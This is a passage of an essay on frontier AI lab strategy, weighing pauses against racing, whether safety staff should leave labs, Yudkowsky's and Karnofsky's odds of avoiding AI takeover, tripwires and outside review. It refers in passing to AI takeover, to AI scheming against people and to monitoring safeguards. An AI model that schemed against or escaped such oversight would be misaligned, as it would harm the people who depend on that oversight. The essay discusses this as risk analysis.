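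Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that stopping AI too much would do far less harm than stopping it too little. She thinks a society that stopped would be unlikely to forget to start again, and compares the opposite worry to a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out in case he never gets warm again. The best objection is that delay also harms people. Amodei recalls in his September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But a global pause, unlike extinction, can be ended whenever people choose. Grace's argument is weaker for a single lab, which may never regain the position it gave up.

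Amodei now wants a slower pace. In September he wrote that over the previous few months he had become convinced that extra spending on safety would not be enough to prevent harm, because prevention also needs time to keep up. He still wants Anthropic to stay at the frontier. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, he says he has repeatedly learned that competitors follow a company's example much more readily when it is at the front. He cites Anthropic's support for a California safety law when regulation was unpopular, and its strict safeguards against biological misuse, as evidence that the company makes real sacrifices.

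In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf accepts that competition is dangerous but doubts that the company winning the race should set its speed. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, doesn't claim to know whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you could do it more safely than others. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that seem to require it. I think this is the most useful criticism of the safer-hands argument, which takes rivals' conduct as fixed even though a leading lab is among the few organisations that might be able to change it.

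### Staying or leaving

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, addresses the employees directly. He admits there are real reasons to stay, above all the information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the company's aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects each company's claim that only it would use the technology morally, because he thinks none of them is ready to build AI safely.

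An employee deciding whether to stay should compare her own work with that of her likely replacement. If she prevents 10 serious mistakes a year and the replacement would prevent 8, staying prevents 2. A well-known researcher may have more effect than that by resigning publicly, but a junior engineer's resignation may have no effect. An employee's departure may also slow the company, which matters more if she makes models more capable than if she tests them.

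Where she goes also matters. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton explains his move to the outside evaluator METR. He believes that competition leads every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic has avoided the worst incidents partly by luck. Bengio has founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build AI that won't scheme against people, and reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He is therefore recruiting, which is a reason to check his optimism about LawZero's approach, though it doesn't make him wrong.

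Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, on the colleagues who stayed. In Coxon's account, many had accepted the race as a fact and tried to do their own work safely, even if they saw a decent chance that everything would spiral out of control. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. The same could be true of the belief that the race is inevitable, since if every lab's staff assume that nobody will stop, they have no reason to ask anyone to.

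Hardly any of the claims in this dispute rest on a base rate in the strict sense.

| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| New technologies develop in whatever direction makes money (Karpf) | A pattern in past technologies, without a count |
| Neither side leaves an arms race first (Bengio) | One case, the 1946 plan for atomic weapons |
| Safety pledges weaken under competition (*The MisAnthropic Statement*) | A few recent and connected cases |
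| Leading labs raise their rivals' standards (Amodei) | One company's experience |
| Anthropic will have less than a month's lead (CA23) | Details of the present race |
| Some companies would follow a pause (Irving) | Details, with no past case of a full pause |
| A late pause could make AI safe enough (Alexander) | Details of alignment research |

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, a joint declaration of November 2026, accuses Anthropic of quietly weakening its pledges while using its reputation for safety to gain power. Its signatories include Soares and Irving, but also Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting faster AI development. Signatures from people with such different aims show that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but they provide little evidence about how likely any plan is to work.

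### Dignity and luck

Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic than most people in this dispute. He has compared designing safety schemes to inventing perpetual motion machines, where the inventor adds another pulley whenever someone points out why the machine can't work. Every such machine has failed, but people are sure the next one will fail because they know the law of physics that forbids it, not because of that base rate. Yudkowsky needs a comparable reason why alignment schemes fail, and it has to come from the details of AI.

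In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that people who expect to lose should aim for "dignity", by which he meant improving humanity's log odds of survival, however low they are. Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker and writer who has long worked on AI risk, responded in 2023 by proposing "success without dignity". He estimated that humanity had a better than 10 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the effort to prevent one hardly grew and produced no surprising insights.

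Karnofsky argues that systems of roughly human ability might be easy to align, or might need only simple measures, such as having some AIs look for flaws in others. Those systems could then do a great deal of safety research, produce a convincing demonstration of danger, or fix security holes faster than hostile AIs could exploit them. He admits that alignment could instead be extremely hard, and that AI might become far more powerful before anyone had used the safer systems. He considers three objections of this kind and thinks each is less than 50 percent likely to be right. If each had a 40 percent chance of being right and they were independent, there would be a 22 percent chance that all three were wrong.

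He adds that most successful human projects look like a mess from close up, and mentions the eradication of smallpox. Smallpox, like aviation, was chosen as an example because it succeeded, so it doesn't show how often such projects succeed. He was also optimistic partly because developers in 2023 trained models mostly to predict text, with only a little reinforcement learning. He expected this to change for the worse, and developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning.

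Their disagreement affects what is worth doing, because the same improvement in the odds adds more percentage points to a moderate chance of success than to a very low one. The table shows the effect of a plan that doubles the odds.

| Chance before | Chance after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 10% | 18% | 8 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |

The forecast still matters because it affects how much a plan can raise the chance of success. At 0.1 percent, ordinary improvements add almost nothing, so it makes sense to look for long shots or try to gain time for a breakthrough. Karnofsky thinks the chance is nearer the middle of the range, where better monitoring, better standards and even good public relations all help. A planner who doesn't know whether he or Yudkowsky is right should give more weight to the possibility that her work matters, because a modest plan is worth 170 times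 as much at 50 percent as at 0.1 percent. A 10 percent chance that Karnofsky is right would be enough to justify the modest plan, unless the same effort spent another way could do much more if Yudkowsky is right.

### Wider margins and tripwires

A lab that expects trouble can build wider margins into whichever plan it chooses. For example, it can stop further from the danger threshold or set aside more time for safety work than it thinks it needs. The evidence for wider margins is good in construction, where past overruns show how much to add, but nobody has tested them on AI safety plans. If alignment research slipped by the same proportion as the students' honours theses, work that a lab expected to finish in a month would take seven weeks, and a lab with a month's lead would run out of time.

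A *tripwire* is a result that triggers an action the lab chose in advance. The lab should specify the test, the score, who decides and what happens next. Anthropic activated stricter safeguards when its policy required them, but it later gave up its promise to pause. Amodei defends that change as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz.

Flexibility has some value because tests raise false alarms. Suppose 5 percent of models are dangerous, and a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 45 dangerous ones and 95 safe ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms are false. A lab that had to abandon every flagged model would soon want to change the rule. It could instead pause for two weeks and run a second test. If that test is equally good and makes independent mistakes, a model that fails both has an 81 percent chance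 of being dangerous. A tripwire is easier to keep if its first step is small, and the lab should save its most drastic commitment for models that fail both tests.

### Plans that fail for different reasons

If two plans each have a 10 percent chance of working, fail independently, and only one needs to work, the chance of success is 19 percent. If the same mistake would ruin both, the chance stays at 10 percent. This is a reason to fund research that doesn't share the leading labs' assumptions, as LawZero's supporters hope to do, though its approach is still unproven. It is also a reason to combine different kinds of safeguards, such as monitoring a model's behaviour and limiting what it can access.

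The same reasoning doesn't justify having more labs. Adding a safeguard helps because a dangerous model has to get past every safeguard to cause harm. But if one lab's failure can cause a catastrophe for everyone, every lab has to succeed. If four labs each have an independent 95 percent chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all four avoid it is only about 81 percent. A founder who starts another lab to diversify the world's bets may therefore increase the overall risk.

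### Outside review and criteria for giving up

Outsiders have less reason to believe in a lab's plan, but they are not automatically better forecasters. The students who predicted when others would finish an assignment were too pessimistic. A reviewer also needs access to the evidence. According to Mowshowitz, METR agreed with an Anthropic risk report that the risk was low but questioned the methods behind it. A reader who saw only the conclusion would have missed the disagreement. Reviewers are most useful if they can publish objections like this without the company's permission and make forecasts that people can later check.

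A lab should also say what would make it give up its plan. Irving's pause nearly has such a criterion, since training resumes if nobody follows. Companies are bad at acting on ambiguous evidence, so the criterion should be easy to apply. "We will resume on 1 March unless a competitor has stopped its frontier training" is better than "we will resume if the pause isn't working". A lab that relies on leading by example could say which practices it expects rivals to copy and by when, and one that relies on its lead over competitors could name the shortest lead that would still be useful.

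There is little evidence that public criteria make anyone stop in time. The abandoned pause pledges were public criteria, and companies rewrote them before they applied. Publishing a criterion at least lets outsiders notice when it changes and ask why, but the criterion probably also needs a binding mechanism to enforce it.

Employees can do the same privately, by writing down what would make them resign and giving the note to a friend outside the company. Bengio says that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and Zarkesh recognised his own motivated reasoning only after leaving Anthropic. People who examined their reasons honestly and stayed are less likely to publish a letter about it, so these accounts don't show how common motivated reasoning is. But writing the note takes only an evening, and an employee who can't think of anything that would make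 her leave may not be judging the plan on the evidence.
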